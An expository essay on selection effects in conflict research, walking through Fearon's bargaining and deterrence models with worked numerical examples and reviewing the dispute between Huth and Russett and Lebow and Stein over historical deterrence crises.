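# Selection effects when inferring the causes of conflict from bargaining breakdowns

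## What could a bargaining breakdown be evidence of?

A bargaining breakdown is a dispute or negotiation that ends in open conflict or without a deal. Examples include wars, strikes, lawsuits that go to trial, and sales that fall through after weeks of haggling. People who study the causes of such events usually start from the breakdowns themselves, since these leave records in archives and court files. But a dispute becomes a breakdown only if one party makes a demand, another refuses it, and neither gives way. The disputes that get this far are not a representative sample of all disputes, and the features they share may reflect this selection as much as the causes of conflict. Political scientists worked this problem out mainly for military deterrence, the use of threats to keep another party from upsetting the status quo, but it also affects researchers who examine only the failed runs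 of AI agents.

### Why costly conflict needs explaining

Fighting uses up money and lives that a settlement would have spared, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of the stakes the war produced. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took this as the central puzzle about war.

His illustration is a game in which two players keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20). That $30 is each player's reservation value, the worst deal a party would accept rather than walk away. Any split that gives each player at least $31 is better for both than fighting.

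In general, let the whole stake be 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B. If neither minds risk, A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to a fight, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. The range between those limits is *a* + *b* wide, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs anything. The width does not depend on *p*, so a stronger A can expect a better deal without a deal being any harder to find.

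The result assumes that the parties are not risk-seeking and that the stakes are divisible. Fearon doubts that the second assumption fails often, because parties can usually pay each other or bring in other issues. If he is right, pointing out that one side was powerful or had much to gain explains little, because it leaves open what kept the two from a deal that both preferred.

### Three explanations, one record

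Observers tend to attribute a bargaining breakdown to high resolve, private information or aggression. Resolve is how much a party values conflict compared with the settlements on offer. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) includes in it the chance of winning, the value of the stakes and the expected costs of the fight. Private information is what one party knows about its own resolve or strength and the other does not. Aggression means that a party prefers conflict even to the status quo.

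The same bargaining breakdown can have different causes, as a dispute over rent shows. Ana pays Ben $1,000 a month for a room. Ben asks for $1,200, Ana offers $1,050, Ben holds out, and at the end of the month she leaves. She has to hire a van, and he has an empty room. Perhaps Ana had high resolve because a friend had a spare bedroom, and she would rather leave than pay more than $1,060. Perhaps leaving hurt her badly, and she would have paid $1,120 and Ben would have accepted $1,080, but each thought the other was bluffing and waited too long. In that case, private information caused the breakdown. Or perhaps Ben wanted the room for his brother, preferred her leaving even to keeping the old arrangement, and asked for $1,200 because she was sure to refuse. In all three cases, their emails would contain the same demand, counteroffer, refusal and notice that she was leaving.

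The difference matters for preventing the next breakdown. Candour about limits would have kept Ana in the room if she and Ben were merely bluffing, but would have changed nothing if Ben wanted her out. Candour would also have worked if Ana held out because of her friend's spare bedroom, which is a problem for the view that her resolve caused the breakdown. If Ben had known about the bedroom and been willing to go as low as $950, he could have asked for $1,060 and kept his tenant. More generally, Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the parties can write any power or resolve they know about beforehand into a settlement. He compares bargaining to poker, where if everyone's cards are known, the players sure to lose will not bet and the winners have little to win.

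So resolve and ignorance of it often combine to cause war, as an adapted version of the $100 game shows. Suppose that A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and that fighting costs A $20 and B either $20 or $5. If B's cost is $20, B will let A have up to $70 before fighting. If it is $5, fighting is worth $45 to B, so B will let A have only $55. A can safely demand $55. Demanding $70 gets A either $70 or a fight worth $30, and is the better bet if A thinks the chance that B's cost is $20 is above five in eight. Fearon proves a broader version in his 1995 article, in which A's best demand carries some risk of war under very general conditions, provided that A's own costs are not too large. If A demands $70 and B fights, B's resolve and A's ignorance of it were both necessary for the war, because B would have accepted the demand if its cost had been $20, and A would have demanded only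 $55 if it had known that B's cost was $5.

A party that would rather fight than concede has a credible threat, but it isn't necessarily aggressive, since it may be content with the status quo. The review *Deterrence theory* (2010) separates the two: credibility depends on how a party ranks conflict against backing down, while the need for deterrence depends on whether anyone wants to change the status quo. Aggression doesn't always rule out a deal either, since a party that prefers war to the status quo may prefer a compromise to both. The bargaining range closes only if a party gains enough from the fighting itself to outweigh the other side's costs (in the notation above, *a* is negative and *a* + *b* is no longer above zero). Fearon sets aside this case, in which a state enjoys fighting for its own sake, as the exception to his puzzle.

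The Russo-Japanese War of 1904, one of Fearon's examples, shows how an observer could misread a breakdown. Someone who saw only Japan's attack would be inclined to attribute the war to Japanese aggression, and Tokyo may indeed have preferred war to leaving Korea and Manchuria as they stood. Yet Fearon reports that almost all historians who have examined the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Russia made no real concessions because its leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence and knew his own reformed army better, put the odds at even. When the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, that alone can rule out any settlement both would prefer to war. In the $100 game, two players who are both sure of victory value fighting at $80 each, and no split of $100 gives both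 of them $80. Japan could not just announce how good its army was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

Fearon gives a fourth possible explanation, a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side would have reason to break it later, as a rising power might once it is stronger. Gartzke thinks that most such cases ultimately result from uncertainty and that the rest are rare, though he acknowledges that this last claim is an assertion. A breakdown caused by a commitment problem would also leave much the same record as one with any of the other three causes.

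### The ladder of choices

The choices that lead to a breakdown help show what it could be evidence of. Fearon's 2002 article represents a crisis as four choices, which the challenger and the defender make in turn. Each can back out at any of its turns. The table lists the choices alongside Fearon's reading of July 1914.

| The choice | Who makes it | If the party steps off here | July 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
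| Challenge, or leave the status quo alone | Challenger | Nothing visible happens | Austria-Hungary and Germany threaten Serbia |
| Resist, or concede | Defender | The challenger gets a concession | Russia mobilises and issues counterthreats on Serbia's behalf |
| Press on, or back down | Challenger | The crisis fades | Austria-Hungary and Germany attack |
| Fight, or yield | Defender | The challenger takes what it wants unopposed | Russia fights |

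A challenge here is the first threat or demand against the status quo. A potential dispute can end in five ways, and only one of them is open conflict. In the other four, the challenger never makes a challenge, the defender concedes, the challenger backs down, or the defender yields at the last moment. Similarly, most landlords who would like $1,200 in rent never ask for it, ask and get it, or ask and drop the matter, and nobody keeps a record of those cases for study.

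Peaceful outcomes are also ambiguous. If no challenge occurs, the potential challenger may have feared resistance, or it may have been satisfied with the status quo, in which case there was nothing to deter. One side can even make a concession before the other has asked for it.

General deterrence prevents a challenge from being made at all, while immediate deterrence makes a challenger back down after it has challenged. Patrick Morgan proposed the distinction in the 1970s, and in *General deterrence* (Morgan 2009) he gives three conditions for the general kind. At least one opponent would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, the other keeps forces and warns that it would respond, and the first never gets beyond preliminary consideration because of that threat. The last condition is hard to confirm, because a researcher would need to show that someone considered attacking and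 why they dropped the idea. Morgan calls general deterrence hard to analyse.

### How parties learn about each other on the way up

Each step of escalation also gives the parties a chance to learn how willing the other side is to fight. Asking reveals little, because a party that wants good terms has reason to exaggerate its willingness. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, its foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning turned out to be sincere, but a government that was bluffing would have said the same thing.

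A costly signal can persuade the other side that a party is resolved, because the act carries a greater expected loss for a party unwilling to fight. Ana would have sent such a signal if she had given written notice during the first week. A tenant who has a bedroom waiting loses almost nothing by giving notice, while one who is bluffing risks having nowhere to live.

Between states, the standard example of a costly signal is the audience cost, the penalty a leader pays for making a threat and then backing down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who does not mean to fight therefore has reason to back down early. In *Signaling Foreign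 Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls signalling through audience costs tying one's hands, and contrasts it with sinking costs, where a government spends money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. Sunk costs fit the definition of a costly signal less neatly, because the government spends the same amount whether or not it means to fight. They can still be informative if only a government that cares enough about the issue would think the spending worthwhile.

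It is uncertain how much audience costs can explain. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two ongoing disputes, one over whether leaders really suffer for backing down and the other over how anyone could tell. The second question is hard to settle because a leader who would be punished heavily for abandoning a threat has good reason not to make one, so the punishment will seldom be observed even if it is real.

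### Selection effect and selection bias

If signals are costly in this way, less resolved parties tend to back down early, as Fearon's signalling model implies, so the parties left at the end of a dispute differ from those that entered it. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because the choices that produce the cases depend on factors that also affect their outcomes. Here, resolve influences both whether a party challenges and whether the challenge ends in a fight.

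Selection bias is the error in an estimate that ignores how the cases were selected. A selection effect exists in disputes whether or not anyone studies them, but whether it causes bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. A historian who counts the casualties of wars makes no mistake by looking only at wars. But someone who uses the same wars to infer how resolve affects the chance of war in disputes generally may be badly wrong, possibly even about whether resolve raises or lowers that chance.

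Fearon is wary of treating the problem as a biased sample that needs correcting. A biased sample must come from some population, and he doubts that general and immediate deterrence are both drawn from a single population of "deterrence encounters". He prefers to see them as two decision points in one process, and to work out what that process should produce at each. This seems right for deterrence, but it does not help an observer who has records only from the last stage, because they cannot check what the process produced at earlier stages.

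Gartzke argues that showing the parties to a war were uncertain about each other's resolve does little to explain why they fought and another pair of states did not. Pairs that stayed at peace must have been uncertain too, because if uncertainty always led to war, the parties would know that war was coming and would no longer be uncertain. He concludes that explaining a single war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. That conclusion relies on his view that uncertainty lies behind nearly all wars between rational states, which one may well reject. Even without that view, claiming that resolve, private information or aggression caused a breakdown implies something about disputes where that factor was absent, or where it was present and the parties settled. Hardly any of those disputes reach the final stage of escalation, so studying only the disputes that do leaves out most of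 the cases needed to test the claim.

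## Why are disputes that reach open conflict not a fair sample?

Parties that are less willing to fight tend to leave a dispute early or never enter it. How much this skews the sample of disputes that end in war depends on what each side expects of the other.

### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented. A potential challenger can leave the status quo alone, which is worth 0 to it, or make a challenge. If the defender gives in, the challenger gets 1. If the defender resists, the challenger can back down, which is worth −0.5, or go to war, which is worth *w*. Challengers' values of *w* are spread evenly from −2 to 1, and each challenger knows its own. The third with *w* above 0 are aggressive, meaning they prefer war to the status quo. The defender resists with a fixed probability, and a defender that resists will also fight if the challenger goes to war.

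At the last choice, a challenger that has met resistance goes to war if *w* is above −0.5 and backs down otherwise. The values from −2 to −0.5 cover 1.5 of the range's 3 units, so half of all potential challengers would back down.

Suppose that the defender resists half the time. A challenger that plans to back down if resisted gets 1 when the defender gives in and loses 0.5 when it resists, for an average of 0.25. This is better than the status quo, so even the least resolved potential challengers challenge. Half of those that meet resistance then back down, and the rest fight. Among those that fight, *w* ranges from −0.5 to 1. Two thirds of that range lies above 0, so 67% of the challengers at war are aggressive, compared with 33% of all potential challengers.

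Suppose the defender now resists 80% of the time. Planning to back down is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so it is no longer worthwhile. A challenger willing to fight expects 0.2 + 0.8*w*, which is positive only if *w* is above −0.25. The values from −0.25 to 1 cover 1.25 units out of 3, so 42% of potential challengers still challenge. All of them would rather fight than back down, so none back down when the defender resists. Of the challengers who end up at war, 80% are aggressive (1 unit out of 1.25).

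Wars are unrepresentative in both cases, but the challengers drop out at different points. When the defender resists half the time, they drop out after the challenge, and a researcher could see this in records of crises where the challenger backed down. When the defender resists 80% of the time, they drop out before the challenge and leave no record. A researcher who compared the two sets of crises would find that resistance stopped half the challengers in the first case and none in the second. Resistance would appear to work better when it was less expected, even though the defender who resists 80% of the time had kept 58% of potential challengers from trying.

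However, the firmer defender ends up in more wars. With these payoffs, 25% of potential disputes end in war if the defender resists half the time (everyone challenges, half meet resistance, and half of those fight), and 33% do if it resists 80% of the time. Some challengers that go to war aren't aggressive, since a third of them in the first case and a fifth in the second would have preferred the status quo to war. They gambled that the defender would give way, and when it resisted, they preferred fighting to backing down.

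### When the defender chooses too

A fixed chance of resistance is unrealistic, because if half of all challengers back down when resisted, a defender with no intention of fighting has good reason to bluff. In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon (1994) analyses a crisis in which both sides choose their actions, with the same four steps as the ladder in his 2002 article. The defender resists by mobilising, which stands for any costly public counterthreat.

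In Fearon's payoffs, *a* is the value of the issue in dispute, *r* is the audience cost of backing down after a show of force, and *w* is the value of war. A second letter shows whether each value belongs to the challenger (C) or the defender (D). Mobilising improves the defender's position in a war by *m* and worsens the challenger's by the same amount. The term *z* is a small number.

| How the crisis ends | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
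|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, no mobilisation, challenger drops the matter | −*z* | *z* |
| Threat, no mobilisation, challenger acts, defender yields | *aC* | −*aD* |
| Threat, no mobilisation, challenger acts, war | *wC* | *wD* |
| Threat, mobilisation, challenger backs down | −*rC* | *rD* |
| Threat, mobilisation, challenger acts, defender yields | *aC* + *rC* | −*aD* − *rD* |
| Threat, mobilisation, challenger acts, war | *wC* − *m* | *wD* + *m* |

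If both sides knew all these values, a challenger that foresaw resistance would threaten only if it was ready to fight, so any counterthreat a defender made would fail. Fearon therefore assumes that each side knows its own value for war but only the range of the other's. The challenger's value is spread evenly from −*j* to *aC*, and the defender's from −*k* to 0, so some challengers can be aggressive but no defender is. A defender prefers war to conceding if *wD* is above −*aD*. The chance of that is *aD*/*k*, which measures how strongly the challenger expects resistance before the crisis begins.

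In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the least resolved parties drop out step by step. Challengers with a low value for war either make no threat or make one and withdraw it if the defender mobilises. Defenders with a low value for war either concede at once or mobilise and then yield if the challenger acts. Each side learns from the other's moves, though often not enough to be certain. A challenger that sees the defender mobilise is right to think war more likely than before, since a defender unwilling to fight risks incurring the audience cost if it mobilises.

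Suppose that in the worked example the issue is worth 1 and the audience cost is 0.5 for both sides. A defender that would never fight loses 1 by conceding. If it mobilises instead, it gains 0.5 when the challenger backs down and loses 1.5 when the challenger acts. It therefore does better by bluffing if more than a quarter of resisted challengers back down. When the defender in the example resisted half the time, half of the resisted challengers backed down, so defenders would have started to bluff, and challengers would have adjusted in turn.

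The results below come from solving Fearon's model with these payoffs for three prior expectations of resistance. Challengers' values for war are still spread from −2 to 1, and *m* is small enough to ignore.

| Chance that the defender prefers war to conceding | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential challengers that make a threat | 100% | 61% | 42% |
| Threatened defenders that mobilise | 41% | 67% | 80% |
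| Mobilised defenders that would really fight | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Resisted challengers that back down | 25% | 18% | 0% |
| Challengers at war that are aggressive | 44% | 67% | 80% |

At 20%, resistance is rare enough that every challenger makes a threat. Some defenders bluff, but their number is limited. If more than a quarter of challengers backed down, more defenders would bluff, and challengers would then have reason to call the bluff. At 50%, two thirds of defenders mobilise. A challenger that plans to back down then just breaks even, with a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.5, so only some of these opportunists make a threat. Defenders mobilise at this rate even though only half would have preferred war to conceding at the outset, because some become willing to fight once yielding would also incur the audience cost. At 80%, no opportunist makes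 a threat, and the results match those of the worked example.

The pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. Fearon reports that the chance of a resisted challenger pressing on never falls as *aD*/*k* rises, although it may stay flat for a while. An equivalent result holds in his more general war-of-attrition model for any distribution of the parties' values for war. In that model, making a state more willing to fight makes its opponent less likely to escalate, but an opponent that does escalate is also less likely to back down.

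### Why credible threats fail more often

In the 20% column of the table, 73% of counterthreats are genuine and a quarter of them work. In the 80% column, all are genuine and none work. Fearon describes this as a paradoxical result of self-selection: in a sample of crises, immediate deterrence tends to fail where the defender's threat is most credible. But he says credibility doesn't cause the failure. In any one crisis, a more credible threat should be more likely to work, all else equal.

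The same payoffs show both effects. A challenger facing a mobilised defender can back down, which is worth −0.5, or press on, which brings either war, worth *w*, or a gain of 1.5 if the defender yields. If 73% of mobilised defenders would fight, challengers back down when *w* is below −1.25, which is true of a quarter of all potential challengers. If every mobilised defender would fight, the cut-off rises to −0.5, and half would back down. Making the defender's threat fully credible therefore doubles its success rate from 25% to 50% for a fixed group of challengers. But the rate across crises falls to 0%, because the challengers who would have backed down no longer make threats.

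Fearon argues that the greater credibility of the defender's threat does not cancel out the challenger's greater motivation, because the challenger had already allowed for that credibility when it decided to make a threat. It therefore learns little new from the counterthreat.

Signs that the defender is likely to fight therefore have different effects depending on when the challenger sees them. An alliance between the defender and the threatened state is an ex ante measure, visible before the challenge. It should discourage challenges, but challengers that threaten anyway should be harder to stop. Evidence of the defender's commitment that emerges only during the crisis is an ex post measure. It can't affect who makes a challenge, so it should make the challenger more likely to back down. A previous crisis between the same two states should work like an alliance, because a resisted challenge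 shows that both states care a lot about at least one issue between them.

Challengers hesitate to threaten a militarily strong defender's vital interests, so strong defenders should face challenges mainly over issues of doubtful importance to them. The challengers in those disputes are counting on the defender not to respond, so they are relatively easy to turn back. A defender's ex ante strength should therefore be associated with success of its threats, even though its ex ante interest is associated with their failure. The formal support for this prediction about strength is weaker, since Fearon establishes it for the case where only the defender's value for war is private. He tested these predictions on historical crises, and the results mostly supported them.

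The July crisis of 1914 is his main illustration of the mechanism. Austrian leaders expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum, so Serbia's mobilisation was believable but did not deter them. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought Russia was about as likely to fight as to stay out, judging by his assistant's diary. Russia's mobilisation convinced him that it would fight, but did not change the outcome. Britain was the power the Germans least expected to fight. After the British foreign secretary's warning reached Berlin on 29 July, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, although German leaders kept hoping until 4 August that Britain would stay out.

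Fearon contrasts this with Germany's use of gunboats in 1903 to make Venezuela pay its debts. German diplomats had asked in Washington beforehand and expected no opposition. When the United States massed its fleet in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, Germany accepted arbitration, even though it is doubtful that President Roosevelt would have gone to war over it. The comparison fits the theory well, but Fearon chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they can't show how common the pattern is. He calls the evidence from 1914 supportive rather than decisive, partly because it relies on a guess about what an earlier British warning would have achieved. Germany's choices were also harder to separate than the model assumes, since Russia's decision might have depended on Britain's.

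### Morrow's earlier model

According to Fearon, Morrow was the first to observe selection effects in a game-theoretic model of crisis bargaining, in *Capabilities, Uncertainty, and Resolve* (1989). The states in Morrow's model make offers and counteroffers rather than military threats, and each can choose between two offers or concede.

In *Military Threats*, Slantchev reports that Morrow also found the costs of war to have complex effects. If the challenger's costs of war rise, the challenger favours peace by being less likely to start a crisis and more likely to back down when resisted. But the defender knows this and is more likely to escalate. Slantchev finds that this can outweigh the challenger's greater caution. In one of his simulations, where the distribution of power heavily favours the challenger, the overall risk of war is 7% if both sides have low costs and 24% if only the challenger's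 costs become high. So even someone who knew how a factor affected each choice could not tell from the direction of its effect on one choice whether it made war more or less likely overall.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Fearon's argument requires that challengers lose something by backing down, because otherwise their threats would reveal nothing about their willingness to fight. In the worked example, if backing down is worth 0 instead of −0.5, every challenger makes a challenge whether the defender resists 50% or 80% of the time, and two thirds of those that meet resistance back down in both cases. The link between expected resistance and failed threats disappears. But only challengers with *w* above 0 go to war, so those that fight are all aggressive, and the wars are even less representative than before.

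Costless talk may convey more than this suggests. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager (2013) uses a model similar to Fearon's and finds that larger costless demands can make a state seem more resolved when both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict and a credible high demand doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In *Multidimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2011) finds that costless signals can dramatically change what the other side believes when two issues are at stake. A threat over one issue is generally most convincing when the opponent is thought to be highly resolved on that issue and not unresolved on the other. If costless demands can separate resolved parties from unresolved ones, this sorting can begin before anyone makes a costly threat.

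A signal may also be costly whether or not the sender backs down, as when a government pays to move troops. Suppose that every challenge in the worked example costs 0.25 up front and that backing down brings no further penalty. If the defender resists half the time, a challenger that plans to back down still expects 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so everyone makes a challenge. Challengers that meet resistance have already spent the money, so two thirds of them back down. If the defender resists 80% of the time, planning to back down is worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. Only the 31% of challengers with *w* above about 0.06 make a challenge, and none of them back down. Expected resistance is again associated with failed threats. The reversal therefore doesn't require a special penalty for backing down, as long as a failed challenge costs the challenger something.

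It is less clear that higher audience costs make states more reluctant to start disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model to monthly escalation decisions from 1993 to 2007 and finds that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes in 81% of directed dyads (pairs of countries considered from one side). In these estimates, audience costs serve as a commitment device. This finding counts against the assumption that audience costs mainly deter challenges, but it doesn't refute the selection argument, which requires only that the penalty fall more heavily on states unwilling to fight. That can be true even if more states make threats overall.

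Military preparations create a bigger difficulty. As Slantchev points out in an article on coercion, they cost money immediately and also improve a state's chances of winning. The defender in *Military Threats* can choose how much to mobilise, so it can respond to a determined challenger by becoming stronger. Slantchev compares disputes in which the challenger believes the defender's stakes are moderate with disputes in which it believes they are high. The table shows one defender, which values the issue equally throughout, at two distributions of power. Mobilisation is in the model's own units.

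| Distribution of power in the defender's favour | Stakes the challenger expects the defender to have | Chance of a challenge | Defender's mobilisation | Chance that the challenger gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Moderate | 91% | 2.66 | 27% |
| 35% | High | 60% | 1.74 | 0% |
| 51% | Moderate | 85% | 2.82 | 42% |
| 51% | High | 32% | 10.37 | 100% |

When the distribution of power is 35%, the result is the same as Fearon's. The expectation of high stakes keeps weaker challengers away, and those that remain are so determined that the defender would have to mobilise more than 5.07 to have any chance of making them give in. Instead, it mobilises less and prepares to fight. At 51%, the challengers are even more strongly selected, but more committed defenders now find it worthwhile to mobilise so heavily that the challenger is sure to capitulate. Less committed defenders still end up at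 war. Averaged over all defenders, though, immediate deterrence works better in high-stakes disputes once the distribution of power is above about 50%, so general and immediate deterrence succeed together.

In Slantchev's model, challengers always select themselves into crises, but a strong enough defender can cancel the effect of this selection on whether its threats work. He also concludes that the effect must persist in every model without military moves, which is a sweeping claim to draw from one model whose simulations on this point assume fairly low costs of war. But his model is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that researchers can't take the direction of the distortion for granted, even when they are sure that the parties selected themselves.

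The most resolved parties also may not be the ones that escalate furthest. Schram and Kenkel (2024) study nuclear crises without assuming a particular bargaining game. In what they call contests of nerves, where states compete by running risks, they find broadly that more resolved states take greater risks of escalation and do better, as Fearon's model would suggest. But resolve can also affect how hard a state competes at lower levels of conflict. In that case, more resolved states may choose less risky or less decisive measures, and researchers could be wrong to assume that the parties to the worst conflicts were the most resolved from the start.

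## What did the deterrence data show once selection was considered?

Two papers studied largely the same crises but disagreed about how often threats made during a crisis work. Huth and Russett's *Testing Deterrence Theory* (1990) defended a dataset in which 34 of 58 defenders' threats had succeeded. Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence* (1990) accepted only 10 cases as real tests and found at most two successes. Fearon's selection argument predicts a gap in this direction, because it implies that credible threats fail more often in a sample of crises. Other explanations also predict this gap, so comparing successes with failures among the 58 crises gives better evidence.

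### Two ways of coding a crisis

The 58 crises date from 1885 onwards, and all involve extended immediate deterrence, in which a challenger threatens one state, the protégé, and a defender threatens to fight on the protégé's behalf. Huth and Russett included a crisis if official statements or actions indicated that leaders on the challenger's side were at least considering force, and if the defender had answered with a threat. They counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger then used force that killed more than about 200 people, or if the defender made substantial concessions under threat. They counted the remaining crises as successes.

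Lebow and Stein wanted documents and other historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to fight. They did not think statements and troop movements could establish intent, since governments deploy troops for many reasons. They and their students coded the cases independently, then met to resolve differences. According to Fearon, they examined 67 cases from two versions of the dataset and discarded 43 because they saw no persuasive evidence that the challenger intended to attack, no credible response from the defender, or both. They concluded, for example, that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that Iraq was probably bluffing when it threatened Kuwait in 1961.

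Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 shows how much the two rules differ. Huth and Russett used British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March, and argued that the movements and Soviet verbal threats were consistent with a possible intention to use force. Lebow and Stein found no evidence that the Soviets were planning an attack, and cited historians who regarded the pressure as purely diplomatic. Both pairs could be right about the facts, because a government can move troops without planning to use them.

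Huth and Russett agreed that intent mattered but thought that Lebow and Stein's method of establishing it was unreliable. Some cases had no available documents, and for the others Lebow and Stein had not set out rules for judging the documents that were independent of the known outcome. Huth and Russett had therefore avoided rating how serious each challenger was. They also argued that a sample of serious attackers suits a study of how leaders with strong motives misjudge risks, which was Lebow and Stein's main interest, but not a test of when deterrence succeeds. Finally, they objected to counting only cases in which the defender had demonstrated resolve, because resolve may help deterrence succeed but a defender can attempt deterrence without it.

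These are good objections, but Huth and Russett did not entirely follow their own rule. As Fearon points out, they wrote in 1988 that they consulted historians to tell bluffs from true intentions. In a note to their 1990 reply, they also said they had deleted some cases after learning that the potential attacker never meant to attack, which is much the same reason Lebow and Stein gave for deleting others.

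### Why the stricter rule finds fewer successes

Fearon argues that excluding doubtful threats should by itself lower the success rate. In his model, bluffs are most common in crises where the challenger expected little resistance, and the challenger is also most likely to back down in those crises. Removing doubtful threats therefore removes many of the successes.

The solutions to Fearon's model given earlier show how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 potential disputes in which the challenger sees a 20% chance that the defender prefers war to conceding, and another 100 in which it sees an 80% chance. In the first group, the defender resists in about 41 disputes, and the challenger backs down in about 10 of those. In the second, the defender resists in about 33, and the challenger never backs down. Deterrence therefore succeeds in about 10 of 74 crises, or 14%. A researcher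 who discarded the first group's crises because about a quarter of the threats on each side were bluffs would have no successes left.

Germany's crises of 1903 and 1914, described earlier, illustrate the difference. In 1903 Germany had expected no American opposition over Venezuela, but in 1914 it knew that it risked war with Russia. Fearon's argument predicts that Germany would be more willing to fight in 1914, and that the American threat would be less credible than the Russian one but more likely to work. All three predictions seem to hold. Historians still disagree about whether President Roosevelt gave Germany a private ultimatum, and Huth and Russett included the case because of the American naval build-up. Requiring clear proof of intent would therefore put a deterrence success, the 1903 case, in doubt while keeping the 1914 failure.

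The kind of evidence Lebow and Stein wanted also tends to appear late in a crisis. A challenger would rather get what it wants through threats than by attacking, so it has reason to try threats first. Fearon notes that by the time it is drawing up war plans, it has probably learned that threats won't work, and another threat from the defender is unlikely to stop it. A challenger that gives up earlier may leave no war plans for historians to find. But it might have won concessions if the defender had not resisted, and in that case it seems fair to say that the defender's threat worked.

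Lebow and Stein also reclassified eight encounters as compellence, in which the defender tries to make a state stop or undo something it has already started. This does little to explain the gap, because by their own count five of the eight attempts succeeded, close to the 59% success rate in Huth and Russett's data.

The low success rate among the remaining 10 cases is consistent with Fearon's argument, but it doesn't favour his explanation over Lebow and Stein's. They believed that a strong motive to challenge biases leaders, who then ignore the defender's threats or react violently to them. If they were right, deterrence would also fail mostly against serious challengers. There are also very few cases. If the 10 were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

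The two pairs also had difficulty deciding what counted as a success. In the Munich crisis of 1938, Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, and the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade him, but he also received major concessions. Huth and Russett coded the crisis as a failure, while Lebow and Stein first called it a partial success and later a failure. Fearon thinks that the traditional theory of deterrence can't settle such cases because it covers only whether the challenger attacks and leaves out bargaining over concessions.

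### Why threats by strong defenders worked

In his 1994 reanalysis, Fearon uses Huth and Russett's coding to examine which threats succeeded. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth had concluded from the same 58 cases that deterrence is more likely to work if the defender can deny the challenger a quick and decisive victory. Huth's model classified 84% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for guessing "success" every time. Fearon accepts that strong defenders did better but disagrees about why. The table gives the success rates for the two comparisons he considers most striking.

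| Crises | Successful threats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor power challenges, major power defends | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| All other crises | 16 of 38 | 42% |
| After 1945, defender has nuclear weapons | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| After 1945, defender has no nuclear weapons | 2 of 9 | 22% |

Fearon's article prints the second row as 16 of 34, or 47%. The 34 must be an error, since 58 minus 20 is 38. His chi-square statistic, which measures how far the split departs from what chance would produce, also equals the reported 12.4 only with 38. With either number, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

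Fearon thinks weak challengers know the balance of forces from the start and, as his model predicts, pick issues that the strong defender may not care about. Iraq, for example, threatened Kuwait shortly after Kuwait had negotiated its independence from Britain. Libya threatened to intervene in Chad in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and let an earlier Libyan advance go unopposed. The traditional explanation is that weaker challengers back down because they realise they would lose. Fearon finds this implausible for small states facing great powers, because they would have to overlook the great power's superiority when they made the threat and then notice it once the defender responded.

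These examples are suggestive, but Fearon gives no general rule for deciding how doubtful the defender's interest was. Huth and Russett's complaint about judging intent after the outcome is known also applies to him. He mentions another possible explanation, that leaders of minor powers may face smaller audience costs when they back down. Such leaders could make opportunistic threats even if they expected resistance, and great powers would then turn back most of those threats whatever the issue.

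For nuclear weapons, the stakes can be measured objectively, if roughly, by whether the defender shared a border with the protégé. Only 1 of the 15 nuclear defenders did, compared with 5 of the 9 others. Fearon also reports evidence that challengers expected resistance in at least six of the nine crises with non-nuclear defenders, but in only one or perhaps two of those with nuclear defenders. He finds at most two crises, over Berlin in 1948 and the Taiwanese-held islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55, in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to back down. Nuclear weapons could therefore be associated with successful threats mainly because they kept challengers from contesting more important issues.

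Huth had dropped nuclear weapons from his model because their estimated effect was not statistically significant. Fearon points out that the estimate was positive and fairly large, but imprecise because only 15 of the 58 defenders had such weapons. In 9 of those 15 crises, according to Fearon's lists, a minor power was challenging a major one, so the nuclear comparison overlaps with the comparison between major and minor powers. In the other six, the challenger was the Soviet Union or China, and the defender's threat succeeded five times. The nuclear pattern therefore doesn't come entirely from major powers facing minor ones, although six crises are too few to establish much.

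Both the traditional view and Fearon's predict that strong defenders will succeed, and they differ only over why, so evidence of such success cannot distinguish between the two theories.

### Did visible interests make threats fail?

On the traditional view, a defender's threats should work more often when it has a strong interest in the protégé, because that interest makes the threats more credible. Fearon's model predicts that these threats will fail more often if the interest was visible before the challenge.

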